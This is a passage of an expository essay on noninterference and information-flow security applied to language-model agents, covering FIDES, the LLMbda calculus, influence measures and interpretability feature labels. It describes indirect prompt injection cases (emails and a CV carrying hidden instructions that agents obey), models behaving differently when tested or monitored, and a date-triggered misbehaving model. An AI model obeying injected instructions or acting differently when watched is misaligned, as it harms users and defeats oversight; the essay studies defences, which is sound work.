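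The same formula applies to trust if "high" means untrusted and "low" means trusted. In the email example, the email body is high and the account number is low. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, credit this reversal to Kenneth Biba. They point out that a program can also damage trusted data without any outside influence, by computing it incorrectly. For example, a model that pays the same wrong account whatever the email contains still satisfies noninterference.

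### Why one run is not enough

A recording of one run can prove that a program broke some security rules, such as never writing to the network after reading a file. Proving that a program violates noninterference requires comparing two runs. Suppose a program outputs 7 when the public input is 3 and the secret is 4, and outputs 13 when the public input is still 3 and the secret is 10. Neither run alone shows a leak, but together they prove that the secret affects the output.

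Clarkson and Schneider's *Hyperproperties* (2009) defines a hyperproperty as a property of a system's whole set of runs. Noninterference is one example. A limit on the average response time is another, since one slow response is acceptable if enough others are fast.

A monitor that watches only one run can miss a leak. Suppose a program sets a public variable l to 0 and then sets it to 1 only if the secret h is 1. When h is 0, the program never changes l after checking the secret, so the monitor has nothing to block. But an observer who finds that l is still 0 learns that h was not 1.

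Restricting what a system does can also create a leak. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so it satisfies a version of noninterference that compares sets of possible outputs. If the system is restricted to always output the secret bit, everything it does was already possible in the original, but it now reveals the secret.

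An engineer can prove noninterference by combining two copies of the program into one and proving that, whenever the copies receive the same low inputs, their low outputs match, even if their high inputs differ. This turns a claim about pairs of runs into a claim about single runs of a program twice the size, which ordinary proof methods can handle. Testing random pairs can refute noninterference but cannot establish it unless the tests cover every pair.

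### A network that cancels its secret

Consider a network with two inputs, l and h, and two hidden units that only add up their weighted inputs. The sum unit holds l + h, the copy unit holds h, and the output is the difference between them:

y = (l + h) − h = l

| l | h | Sum unit | Copy unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 10 | 13 | 10 | 3 |

Noninterference holds because h never changes the output, although h passes through both hidden units. A tool that tracks data flow would still report a violation. The usual rule, given in lecture slides by Chong, a computer scientist at Harvard, is that a sum takes the more restrictive label of its two parts. Under this rule, both hidden units and their difference are labeled high.

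If the output is instead the sum unit minus 0.9 times the copy unit, it equals l + 0.1h. The two rows of the table then give 3.4 and 4.0, so this network does leak h. The tool gives both networks the same label because it records which values went into a calculation but not whether they cancel.

Methods that examine internal states can mislead here too. A probe could read h perfectly from the copy unit, so the claim that the network does not represent h would be false. If a researcher replaced the copy unit's value in the first row with its value from the second, the output would be 7 − 10 = −3. The copy unit affects the output, but the input h does not, because h always changes both units together.

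The cancellation also depends on exact arithmetic, so a proof of noninterference has to cover the arithmetic that the machine performs. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 1 + 100,000,000 rounds to 100,000,000. With l = 1, the network outputs 1 when h = 0 but 0 when h = 100,000,000. With this rounding, the alarm would be correct unless the developer limited the inputs, for instance to whole numbers from 0 to 8 million.

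A tool that checks arbitrary programs and never misses a leak must reject some secure programs. Sabelfeld and Myers show this with a program that does nothing unless h is 1. If h is 1, it runs another program P, which uses only low data, and then sets l to 1. If the definition ignores runs that never finish, the whole program is secure exactly when P never finishes, so deciding whether it is secure again requires solving the halting problem. Like Rice's theorem, this result does not apply to a fixed network with a limited range of inputs.

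### Programs that may not finish

A program can leak a secret by failing to finish. If it loops forever when the secret h is 1 and stops otherwise, an observer who sees it stop knows that h is not 1. To exclude such leaks, a tool has to prove that loops finish or ban loops that depend on secrets, and such a ban would reject many useful programs. Most tools therefore enforce termination-insensitive noninterference, which in its simplest form requires the low outputs to agree only if both runs finish.

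People often defended this version by claiming that it allows a leak of at most one bit per run. Askarov, Hunt and colleagues showed in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit* that this is false for programs that produce output as they run. Their example program outputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, then enters an endless loop after it outputs the secret number. If the secret is 5, the observer sees the numbers from 0 to 5 and then nothing. Leading tools accept this program because the secret affects only whether the program outputs another number, not what that number is.

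Askarov and colleagues also proved that an attacker can do no better than this kind of slow count. The weaker property therefore protects short secrets poorly, since a four-digit PIN would take at most 10,000 outputs. It protects long random keys well, because a random 256-bit key would take far more outputs than any computer could produce.

A single pass through a neural network always finishes, but the time it takes might still depend on a secret. An observer may also be able to measure the machine's power consumption. Sabelfeld and Myers stress that a system protects secrets only relative to a model of what attackers can observe. If an attacker can time the responses, response time has to count as a low output.

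### Random outputs

A language model usually draws its tokens at random, so two runs may differ even if the secret has no effect. Probabilistic noninterference compares probabilities instead. For any two secrets h₁ and h₂ and every low output y, it requires

P(y | l, h₁) = P(y | l, h₂)

Comparing only which outputs are possible would be too weak a test. Sabelfeld and Myers discuss a program that sometimes outputs a person's real four-digit PIN and otherwise outputs a random number from 0 to 9999. Every number is possible whatever the PIN is, but if the program chooses between the two with equal probability, the real PIN is about 10,000 times as likely to appear as any other number.

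A developer could instead treat the random draws as one more low input and require the outputs to match whenever the draws do. This requirement implies the probabilistic version but is stricter, because a secret could change which draw leads to which output without changing any probabilities.

### Limits in bits

Even a program that checks a PIN violates strict noninterference, because a rejected guess rules out one possible PIN. A quantitative version allows a limited leak. If all 10,000 four-digit PINs are equally likely, the PIN contains about 13.3 bits of information, and one guess reveals about 0.0015 bits on average.

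Small leaks add up. For example, 5,000 different wrong guesses rule out half the PINs, which leaks one bit. Clarkson and Schneider therefore include a policy that limits the leak over every series of experiments to less than k bits. The average also doesn't show that a correct first guess, though rare, reveals all 13.3 bits.

A limit on influence, measured in bits, is harder to connect to safety when the concern is trust. With one bit of influence, an email can determine which of two accounts is used, and one of them may belong to a thief. The limit restricts how many different outcomes the email can cause, but not how bad they are.

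### Permitted releases

Sometimes a system has to reveal part of a secret, as when a company publishes the average of its employees' confidential salaries. Computer scientists call this kind of deliberate release declassification. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, classify declassification policies by what a system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens and when.

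A policy on what a system releases can use an expression e whose value may become public. The program must then satisfy

if s₁ =_L s₂ and e(s₁) = e(s₂), then C(s₁) =_L C(s₂)

If e is "h mod 2", the program may reveal whether h is odd or even but nothing else about it. For the salaries, e is the average of the original values. Suppose two employees earn either 30,000 and 50,000 or 20,000 and 60,000. The average is 40,000 in both cases, so the program must give the same output. A program that replaced the second salary with the first and then published the average would output 30,000 in one case and 20,000 in the other, so the policy excludes it.

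The formula can permit more than its author intended. Suppose a policy lets a program release a hash of a password, a scrambled version that is very hard to reverse. If every password has a different hash, two runs can agree on the hash only if they have the same password, so the formula also lets the program output the password itself. The formula permits the program to output anything that someone with unlimited computing power could recover from the hash.

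A policy on what a system releases may also fail if it ignores who controls the release. Sabelfeld and Sands imagine a shop that is allowed to reveal four digits of a credit card number per purchase. An attacker who can choose which four could collect all 16 over four purchases. One answer is to require that attackers who can influence the system learn no more than those who only watch it.

Rushby illustrates a policy on where information may be released with a device that encrypts messages before they enter a network. The text of a message is meant to reach the network only through the encryption unit, while the address goes through a separate bypass. The policy does not establish that either part works correctly, so the device would still satisfy it if the bypass also let the text through. A policy on when information may be released might allow a seller to release it only after the buyer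 has paid.

Policies on untrusted input need similar exceptions. An assistant that pays invoices may have to take the amount from an email, so a useful policy would let the email affect the amount but not the account.

### Who chooses the labels

Noninterference is an attractive template for mechanism-level claims because it refers only to inputs and outputs. A security label can record the data's source, such as an outside email, without anyone deciding what an activation represents. What the cancelling network's hidden units represent makes no difference, as with Shagrir's three-voltage gate.

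People still have to choose the policy. Goguen and Meseguer describe four stages: find out what security a community needs, express those needs as a formal requirement, model the system, and prove that the model meets the requirement. They regard only the proof as purely mathematical. If a user copies text from a stranger's email into their own instructions and the system labels all instructions as trusted, the proof still holds, but the stranger's text can affect the payment.

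The same information can also arrive through two inputs. Suppose a developer proves that a model's date field never affects its output. The proof compares runs that differ only in the date field, so any news articles in the prompt stay the same. The claim could therefore be true of the model in Hilton's example, which misbehaves once it infers from the news that the year is 2032. Goguen and Meseguer explicitly left aside the similar problem of people inferring secrets from information they are allowed to see. To rule out the misbehaviour in Hilton's example, the developer would have to label the articles as high too. The model then couldn't use them in any output the claim covers unless the policy permitted it.

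## Noninterference applied to language-model agents and to networks

A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly prompts a model for the next action and carries it out by calling tools, such as functions that read email or pay invoices. The program adds each tool's result to the conversation, so the model receives the user's instructions and text from strangers as one stream. In an indirect prompt injection, an outsider exploits this by hiding instructions in a document the agent will read. For example, a user might ask for a summary of recent emails, one of which contains an instruction to forward the top email in the mailbox to an outside address.

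Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, argue that neither training models to resist such instructions nor filtering the instructions out guarantees protection. FIDES, the system they built at Microsoft, puts the protection in ordinary software around the model.

### How FIDES handles an email

FIDES attaches two security labels to each piece of data, one for whether its source is trusted and one for who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result keeps the restrictions of all its inputs. If Ann, Bob and Cem may read one file and Bob, Cem and Dee may read another, only Bob and Cem may read a text derived from both. Anything derived even partly from untrusted data is untrusted.

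By the same rule, each of the model's replies takes the combined label of the whole conversation, so a single untrusted email makes every later reply untrusted. To avoid this, when a tool's result has a stricter label than the conversation so far, FIDES stores the result in a variable and adds only the variable's name to the conversation. The planner (the model that chooses the tool calls) can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents, or send it to a second, quarantined model, which has no tools and whose answer goes into a new variable.

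Before each tool call, FIDES compares the labels with a policy. The policy may require that the planner chose a consequential call, such as a payment, in a trusted context. If a call sends data out, the policy may also require that every recipient is allowed to read it.

Suppose a user asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting:

1. The planner calls the email tool, and FIDES hides the emails in a variable.
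2. The planner asks the quarantined model whether they contain a meeting request, and allows it to answer only yes or no.
3. The planner looks at the answer. Its context now includes untrusted data, but only one bit of it.
4. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into another variable.
5. The planner passes that variable to the calendar tool. FIDES allows the call if the policy accepts one untrusted bit.

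The email can therefore affect whether the agent creates an event, but it cannot make the planner call a payment tool instead. It can still supply a false time or an unwanted guest, because the event details come from the email. A stricter policy could require those details to come from a trusted source too, but then the agent could not do the task.

### The guarantee for secrets

Costa and colleagues considered noninterference too restrictive for secrets, because the agent could hardly call any tool with public effects after reading one. They prove a weaker property, explicit secrecy. Let g be the overall effect on stored data of the particular steps the agent took. For any two sets of stored data d₁ and d₂ that agree on all public values,

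g(d₁) =_L g(d₂)

Explicit secrecy holds the agent's steps fixed and varies only the secrets, so it ignores what an observer could learn from the agent's choice of steps. Suppose an agent reads a confidential diagnosis and uses it to choose between two tools, each of which posts its own fixed public notice. The text of each notice doesn't depend on the diagnosis, so explicit secrecy permits either call, even though anyone who sees which notice appeared learns something about the diagnosis.

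The proof also assumes that the model is deterministic, and it leaves out side channels such as timing and the length of network packets.

### Task results

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments, and 36 tasks that an attacker tries to inject. The table shows the percentage of user tasks each agent completed when there was no attack, and the number of attacks that succeeded in a separate test. All three agents used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

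| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 152 |
| Labels and checks, no variables | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 0 |
| FIDES | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 0 |

FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks on average than the agent with labels and checks alone. With o1, a model better at reasoning, the lead grew to 16 points. Many of the remaining failures were intended. For instance, several banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, and FIDES blocks payments once the planner has read that file.

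The absence of successful attacks is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels fitted the attacks in advance. They also did not count attacks that only altered text, or actions the policy allowed. The result shows that the checks worked given suitable labels, but an organisation would have to choose its labels without a list of future attacks.

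*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people would have to step in if they could approve calls that broke the policy. Using OpenAI's o3-mini, FIDES completed 50.1 per cent of AgentDojo tasks with no approvals, compared with 24.3 per cent for an agent that needs approval for every consequential call. The paper's own agent, Prudentia, reached 59.1 per cent. It is built on FIDES, but its planner receives the policies and can take them into account.

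Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse an untrusted document, which changes its label to trusted. If a harmless email lists ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But if the user overlooks a malicious instruction in an email they endorse, later checks will treat that instruction as trusted.

### The LLMbda calculus

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, prove full noninterference for a class of agents. They extend the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language in which every value is a function, with security labels and three operations on a conversation: prompting the model, temporarily copying the conversation, and clearing it. They write that FIDES guarantees noninterference for trust and explicit secrecy for confidential data, but only for a fixed form of program.

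Their theorem establishes termination-insensitive noninterference at every level of label, for an agent's conversations as well as its results. When the labels track trust, this means that changing an untrusted email cannot change anything labelled trusted, as long as the runs with the original and changed emails both finish.

The theorem does not hold for every program that inspects labels. Suppose there are three levels, low, medium and high, and a value carries a medium label on the outside. Underneath, it may be plain data or it may carry a second, high label. The two cases look identical to a low observer. A program that asks "is this at most medium?" gets yes in the first case and no in the second, and because the answer carries a low label, the observer can tell the cases apart. Garby and colleagues therefore prove the theorem for three groups of programs:

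- programs that never test labels;
- programs that use only one label above the lowest;
- programs whose tests either run forever on failure or return an answer with a suitably strict label.

The proof treats the model as an unknown but fixed function from conversations to responses, so it holds whatever the network computes. A model that samples its words at random would need a probabilistic version of the proof, which the paper leaves to future work. The proof also assumes that all data is in the program from the start, whereas a real agent fetches data from outside as it runs.

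In one example, an agent must find the sender of the last email and send that person a meeting reminder. The email contains an injected instruction to send a cancellation instead, and an ordinary agent followed it. A second agent wrote its program before reading the email and used a quarantined model only to extract the address. It sent the reminder, and the theorem guarantees that no change to the email could alter the subject or body of any message the program sends.

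The guarantee does not cover the recipient. The address comes from the email and keeps its untrusted label, but the example's policy checks only the subject and body. A different injected text could therefore make the agent send a correct reminder to a stranger.

### Harm from trusted input

Because the theorem holds for any fixed model, it also holds for one that developers have trained to steal. Suppose the user writes "pay this month's rent" and the planner fills in a thief's account number that it learned in training. No untrusted text has entered the conversation, so the call passes the check. FIDES assumes that the user, the planner and the tools are trustworthy. Kolluri and colleagues likewise exclude malicious instructions in trusted sources, and mistakes a model makes without any attack.

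One AgentDojo task shows a milder version of the problem. The user asks the agent to change a password if a suspicious transaction has occurred. FIDES hid the untrusted transaction descriptions from the planner but showed it the dates and amounts. The planner classified a large payment as suspicious and changed the password without reading any description. This counted as a success and broke no policy, but by the same reasoning the planner would change the password after an ordinary rent payment.

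### Measuring influence inside the model

To be safe, FIDES gives every reply the combined label of the conversation, because any token in a transformer can affect any later one. A tool that tracks only possible influence therefore has to spread labels to everything. In *GIF*, Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) call this severe taint explosion and argue that strict noninterference is too strong a target for language-model agents.

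Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and others for picking out the messages that seem to have influenced a reply and regenerating the reply from those alone. The new reply needs only their labels. This is safer than just deleting labels, although the content of the dropped messages may have affected the decision to drop them.

Štorek and colleagues, who work at Columbia University, measure influence instead. Their Geometric Information Flow (GIF) starts from the embeddings of a passage, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens when they enter the model. It considers small random changes U to these numbers, with variance τ, and asks how much information the next token Y carries about them. Computing this exactly is impractical for a large model, so the method uses an estimate:

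GIF = ½ log det(I + τM)

The matrix M describes how strongly each small change in the embeddings shifts the probabilities of the next token, and I is the identity matrix. The researchers proved, and checked in Lean, that

information about U in Y ≤ GIF + o(τ)

where o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ. In their example, an agent screens job applicants, and one CV contains an instruction to recommend its author at a salary of $200,000. The agent obeys. GIF attributes 82 bits of influence to the injected instruction, 27 to the employer's hiring criteria and 16 to the rest of the text. Across three benchmarks, the method flagged nearly all the harmful flows.

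The guarantee covers only tiny changes around one prompt, whereas an attacker can replace the whole passage. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, prove that the two can come apart completely. Suppose a number u in the input determines whether a model approves a payment:

P(approve) = 1 / (1 + e⁻²⁰ᵘ)

If u = 1, the model approves with near certainty, and it still does so if u falls to 0.9. The measure behind GIF is then below one in a million. But if an attacker changes u to −1, the model almost certainly refuses. A low score is therefore least informative when a model is confident. In the call sites that Xu and colleagues studied, Qwen3-8B gave a single token more than 99 per cent of the probability in one output out of five.

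Their own tool, Sightline, measures the attention from the output to each input. They prove that small changes can spread from one token to another only through attention, but also that an input with almost no attention can determine the output if it changes enough. They therefore bound the average error rate. Suppose they have 999 groups of related software projects and take one input that the output used from each group. Sightline scores these 999 inputs, and the tenth-lowest score becomes the threshold below which it removes labels. If a new case comes from the same population, the chance that Sightline wrongly removes its label is at most 10 in 1,000.

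At that setting, Sightline removed 44 to 66 per cent of the unnecessary labels. Only 12 to 14 per cent of inputs had no effect on the output, so it removed roughly 5 to 9 per cent of all labels, though the reductions can add up over a long conversation. The 1 per cent limit depends on new cases resembling the old ones, and an attacker who knows how the tool works has an incentive to write an email that doesn't resemble them, so a developer who wants certainty still has to let the labels spread.

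### Checking two runs of a network directly

The alternative to measuring influence is to prove noninterference for the network itself, by joining two copies of it. Take a small network whose two hidden units replace negative totals with zero:

y = max(0, l + h) − max(0, h)

A verifier looks for a value of l and two values of the high input h that make the copies' outputs differ. Each unit is either on or off, so the four units in the two copies allow at most 16 cases, and within each case the outputs are simple sums. If l and h can never be negative, the verifier only needs to check the case with all units on. Both outputs then equal l, which proves noninterference. If h may be negative, the verifier finds a counterexample: with l = 3, the output is 3 when h = 4 but 0 when h = −5.

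Researchers use the same construction to check fairness, for example that changing an applicant's sex never changes a network's decision about a loan. The networks are usually small and take a dozen or so facts about each person. The number of cases to check can double with every unit. Reluplex, a verifier that Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford published in 2017, could check claims about single runs of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden units. Two copies of such a network have 600 units and up to 2⁶⁰⁰ cases. A good verifier can skip most of them, but the second copy still adds a lot of computation.

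Language models are far beyond this range. Qwen3-8B, a fairly small one, has 1,152 attention heads, each of which may compare thousands of tokens. Attention also multiplies activations together, so the computation no longer reduces to simple sums once we fix which units are on.

A developer can still check exactly whether a quarantined model's answer affects the planner's next action in one fixed conversation. If the quarantined model may return only yes or no, the developer can run the planner once with each answer and compare the probabilities of its next action. Two runs are enough for that conversation, but a different user request would need two more.

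### Whether a model acts the same when someone is testing it

Noninterference is a poor way to state the claim "the model acts the same whether or not it is being tested". The test would be the high input and the task would be the low one, but a model has no separate input for being tested. If a prompt from a test is identical to one from ordinary use, the model must respond with the same probabilities, so the claim is trivially true. If the prompts differ, the low inputs differ too, and noninterference does not require the responses to match.

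Labelling the clues that a prompt is a test does not help much, for the same reason as with news articles that reveal the date. Almost anything in a prompt could be such a clue, so a developer would end up labelling the whole prompt. Noninterference would then require that the prompt not affect the model's output, which would make the model useless.

The claim therefore needs a list R of matched pairs, each with a test x and a real case x′ that deserves the same treatment. It also needs a function g that picks out the behaviour of interest, such as whether the model deletes an audit log, because the exact words will differ. For every pair in R, the claim requires

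P(g(y) | x) = P(g(y) | x′)

Whoever chooses R has to describe what counts as a test and which differences should not matter. For example, an invented company name should not affect whether the model deletes a log, but written permission to delete it should. These are judgements about texts and situations, so the statement still does not attribute anything to the model's activations.

Replaying a real prompt word for word avoids the need to match pairs, but only for the first response. In a longer task, the agent soon takes an action the recording does not cover, so the tester has to invent the tool's reply. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), a second-hand summary, warns that inconsistent replies and data can reveal the test.

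The difficulty is practical. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. According to a Chinese news account, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the institute also found that models sometimes perform differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them.

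Noninterference fits monitoring better than testing if monitoring is disclosed to the model in one line of the prompt. A tester can then run the same prompt with and without that line, and any difference in the probabilities is due to the line. The result would not cover a model that infers monitoring from other details.

Hiding data as FIDES does could make part of the claim about testing provable. If a test and a real case have the same user request and tools, and the planner sees only variable names, its context is identical in both, so it must choose its calls with the same probabilities. This no longer holds once the planner has to read a variable's contents. Costa and colleagues count 44 per cent of AgentDojo's banking tasks as requiring a plan that depends on the data. Even in the other tasks, the quarantined model may read the bank balances, and its output could depend on whether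 they look real.

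## Whether these claims need labels for internal features

FIDES can mark an email as untrusted without anyone knowing what the model's activations represent. Many interpretability researchers start from the activations instead, and hope to support safety claims with feature labels. If mechanism-level claims needed such labels, they would depend on what the features represent and on how accurate the labels are.

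### How researchers find features

The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, which some anomaly detectors also use. It rebuilds a network's activations h from a long list of directions d, using only a few of them at a time:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each number z measures how active a feature is, and most are zero on any one input. Training adjusts the autoencoder to make this total small, where λ sets the penalty for activity:

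(squared error in rebuilding h) + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

Suppose h is (3, 4) and the available directions are d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild h exactly as 3d₁ + 4d₂ or as 5d₃. The activity adds up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so training favours d₃ only because of the penalty on total activity.

The features researchers find depend partly on the tool they use. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of an autoencoder's features reappear when researchers train it again from a different random start. A specific feature can also activate in place of a general one. For example, a feature for words beginning with S may stay inactive on "short" because a separate feature for that word is active.

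### How they write and test labels

People cannot label millions of features by hand, so language models write most of the labels. In the procedure that *SAEBench* (2025) uses, a model reads texts that activate a feature, with the activating tokens marked, and writes a short explanation that serves as the label. In a test called detection, a second model is given the label and 14 unmarked texts, ten random and four that activate the feature, and predicts which of them activate it. In a related test called fuzzing, the model is given texts with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks fit the label.

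*Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a feature that was active on words such as "said" and "statement" in news reports. Its label covered speech attribution, prepositional phrases and "formal contextual markers". This label would fit part of almost any newspaper article, yet it got respectable scores of 0.84 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing.

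High scores can also come from the way researchers build the test. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined stored fuzzing results for 500 features of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Most of the activating texts had been cropped so that the feature's strongest token was in the middle. A rule that ignored the label and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked scored 0.979 in accuracy, while the language models that read the label scored 0.838. Chen had to reconstruct which tokens were marked, and found little sign that the models had used this shortcut. But a score of 0.838 on such a test is weak evidence that a label is right.

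Chen then cut texts at random points, which removed the clue, and had a commercial model predict each feature's activity token by token. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activity. With labels shuffled between features, the correlation fell to 0.013. The labels clearly carried information, but a correlation of 0.331 corresponds to only about 11 per cent of the variation in activity. Some of the shortfall may be due to the predicting model rather than the labels.

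Predicting when a feature is active is also different from predicting what it does. Researchers test a feature's effects by steering, which means raising its activity and observing how the output changes. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), AI agents searched for features that matched given concepts. Several agents found features that separated the relevant texts from others almost perfectly, but very few of these features steered the model reliably. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites cases in which steering pushed the output in the opposite direction from the one intended. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) suggests that this happens because one feature may function differently in different contexts.

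Labels do better in some settings. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), researchers edited road images to turn a green light red or to add a stop sign or a pedestrian. The features that responded to these edits also tended to make the driving system brake harder when the researchers increased their activations directly. Labels can also come from a feature's effects. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026), researchers add a feature to a model's activations while the model processes a blank image, then use the model's description of the image as the label.

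### Listing every feature

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) proposed using features to support claims that a model will never do something, such as deliberately deceive. If researchers could "identify and enumerate over all features", they would have a complete list of the parts the network computes with. They could then try to show that no dangerous mechanism exists among them. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) calls this proposal enumerative safety. Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, called it vague and highly speculative when he returned to it in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023).

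The list of features would have to be complete. The Alignment Forum post *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, notes that Anthropic trained an autoencoder with 34 million features and suspected there might be orders of magnitude more. Training a larger autoencoder would not show when to stop, because a large enough one could assign a separate feature to every example. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes using three features for colour and three for shape. An oversized autoencoder might instead list nine features, one for each combination, and its list would not show how the network combines colour and shape.

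Some of what a network does may not correspond to any feature. The post's example is AlphaZero, a chess system that combines a network with a search program. If AlphaZero ranks one move above another because of a search 200 moves deep, it may have no internal state that represents the reason. The author concludes that features are useful for showing that a model represents something worrying, but doubts that they can support a guarantee that the model contains nothing worrying.

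The labels would also have to be right. If 99.9 per cent of 34 million labels were correct, 34,000 would still be wrong, and the developer would not know which. Even with perfect labels, someone would have to decide which features are dangerous. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026), people read the labels and marked those related to safety. One feature they marked concerned legislation on child safety and abuse, which is not dangerous even though it concerns harm.

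*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) reports features for deception and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, and steering them changed the model's output in ways that matched the labels. The paper does not treat the mere existence of such features as a reason to change one's view of how dangerous the model was. A model needs some representation of deception to recognise a fraudulent email. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists how to distinguish features that recognise deception from mechanisms that produce it as an open question. Harm could also come from a combination of ordinary features, such as "the supervisor is away" and "transfer the money", and a list of 34 million features contains about 580 trillion pairs.

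### An argument that labels are unavoidable

These difficulties would matter less if safety claims could do without labels. One argument that they cannot runs as follows:

1. A safety claim has to separate harmful mechanisms from harmless ones.
2. Whether a mechanism is harmful depends on its effects in the world.
3. Something must therefore connect the mechanism to the world.
4. Only a label for what the network's internal states are about can do that.

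A thought experiment supports the argument, but only as far as the claim that a connection is needed. Suppose a studio trains a network to drive forklift trucks in a video game. The network receives the picture from a camera on the truck and outputs two numbers, one for speed and one for steering. Players enjoy crashes, so the network has learned to speed up when a human figure is ahead. Someone later copies the weights into the controller of a real forklift in a warehouse. The game was so realistic that the real camera produces the same pictures, so the network computes the same activations and outputs for each one. A speed output of 1, which moved a drawing across a screen in the game, now drives a three-tonne machine at a worker.

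Any claim about the computation alone is true in both places or false in both, so it cannot explain why only the warehouse is dangerous. A proof that the speed output is always 0 would not establish safety if an engineer had wired the motor to run at full power when it receives 0, so the bridge premise has to include what the outputs control.

But the game and the warehouse differ in where a cable leads. An engineer can trace that cable without knowing what any activation represents, so feature labels are not the only way to connect a mechanism to the world.

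### Trusted sets, output classifiers and sources

A trusted set makes the connection through past events. Someone has to confirm that nothing bad happened on those inputs, which is a judgement about the world rather than about activations. That judgement holds only for the setting in which it was made. If the forklift's trusted set came from the game, a detector would find the same mechanisms in the warehouse and raise no alarm. The developer would need trusted runs from the warehouse, and someone to check that no one was hurt in them. A detector may also need content to divide up mechanisms, since nobody has found a principle that separates a schemer from a harmless planner without it.

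With a classifier on outputs, people judge what the outputs would do. For the forklift, the classifier could reject any speed above 0 while a laser scanner detects something within two metres. Whoever writes this rule has to know that the network's output controls a motor, but not why the network produced it. For a language model, the classifier has to interpret content, but only the content of the output. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, warn that an AI system could produce English sentences and not mean what we mean by them. This makes little difference here, because a fraudulent email can deceive its reader whatever the model meant by it.

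Claims about the source of an input require the least interpretation, because people make their judgements beforehand, when they choose the security labels and the policy. A developer might prove that nothing from the forklift's network can affect the emergency brake. The proof would be equally valid in the game, but it protects someone only if the brake is on a real forklift.

So the argument's last step is false. Each substitute avoids labels for internal states, but none avoids human judgement about what is harmful. A defender of labels could reply that people can judge only the harms they can recognise. If a model writes a program with a flaw that no classifier can detect, an active feature correctly labelled "hiding a flaw from the user" would be the only warning. This is the best reason to want labels, and a developer could use one as an extra alarm. But labels also depend on judgements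 about example texts, and if nobody can recognise the hidden flaws in those texts, nobody will know to give the feature that label. The reply therefore works best when the feature is also active on flaws that people can recognise.

### What a feature is about in the warehouse

The defender also assumes that a correct label exists. In the forklift network, one feature is active when a human figure is ahead. That feature could be about figures in a game or about people.

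In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), the philosophers of language Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever say they think an AI system's content depends on its surroundings and history, not on its computation alone. They compare looking for content inside a network to examining a banknote under a microscope to find out why it is valuable, when its value comes from how people use it.

Cappelen and Dever's main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary network that rates loan applicants. They propose that its output means "high risk" because programmers trained it on cases that people had marked as high risk. This adapts Kripke's theory of names, on which "Paris" refers to Paris because of a chain of uses leading back to the city. The proposal doesn't settle what the output means if the programmers marked three reliable borrowers as high risk by mistake. It could mean "high risk" or "high risk or one of those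 three". Cappelen and Dever suggest choosing the account of meaning that would give the system's users the most knowledge.

They apply this mainly to outputs, and regard internal states as a harder case. If we extend it to the forklift's feature, training links that feature to game figures. The feature may keep that content after the move, in which case its correct label in the warehouse is "game figure" even when the truck is heading for a worker. Or the new surroundings may change its content to "person", although the weights have not changed. Cappelen and Dever raise a similar question about a network that learns to recognise ducks in Oslo and is then emailed to Austin, but do not settle whether the copy is still about ducks. In either case, an engineer could not work out the label from the weights alone, and one who knew enough about the surroundings to work it out would already know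 that the truck was real.

On the opposing view, content can be read from a system's internal structure. Cappelen and Dever illustrate this with a short program that divides 5,009 by every smaller number from 2 upwards, finds no divisor and prints that 5,009 is prime. The program's steps explain why its output is about being prime. A trained network is much harder to read. But if separately trained networks tended to develop the same internal structure, that structure might reflect the world they learned about. Barez and colleagues find good support for the idea that different models develop similar algorithms, but less for the idea that their representations converge.

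If this view is right, a careful enough study of the forklift network could find the correct label, perhaps "upright figure with two legs". The label would be the same in the game and the warehouse because the structure is the same. It would help predict when the truck speeds up, but it would not show that the truck was real.

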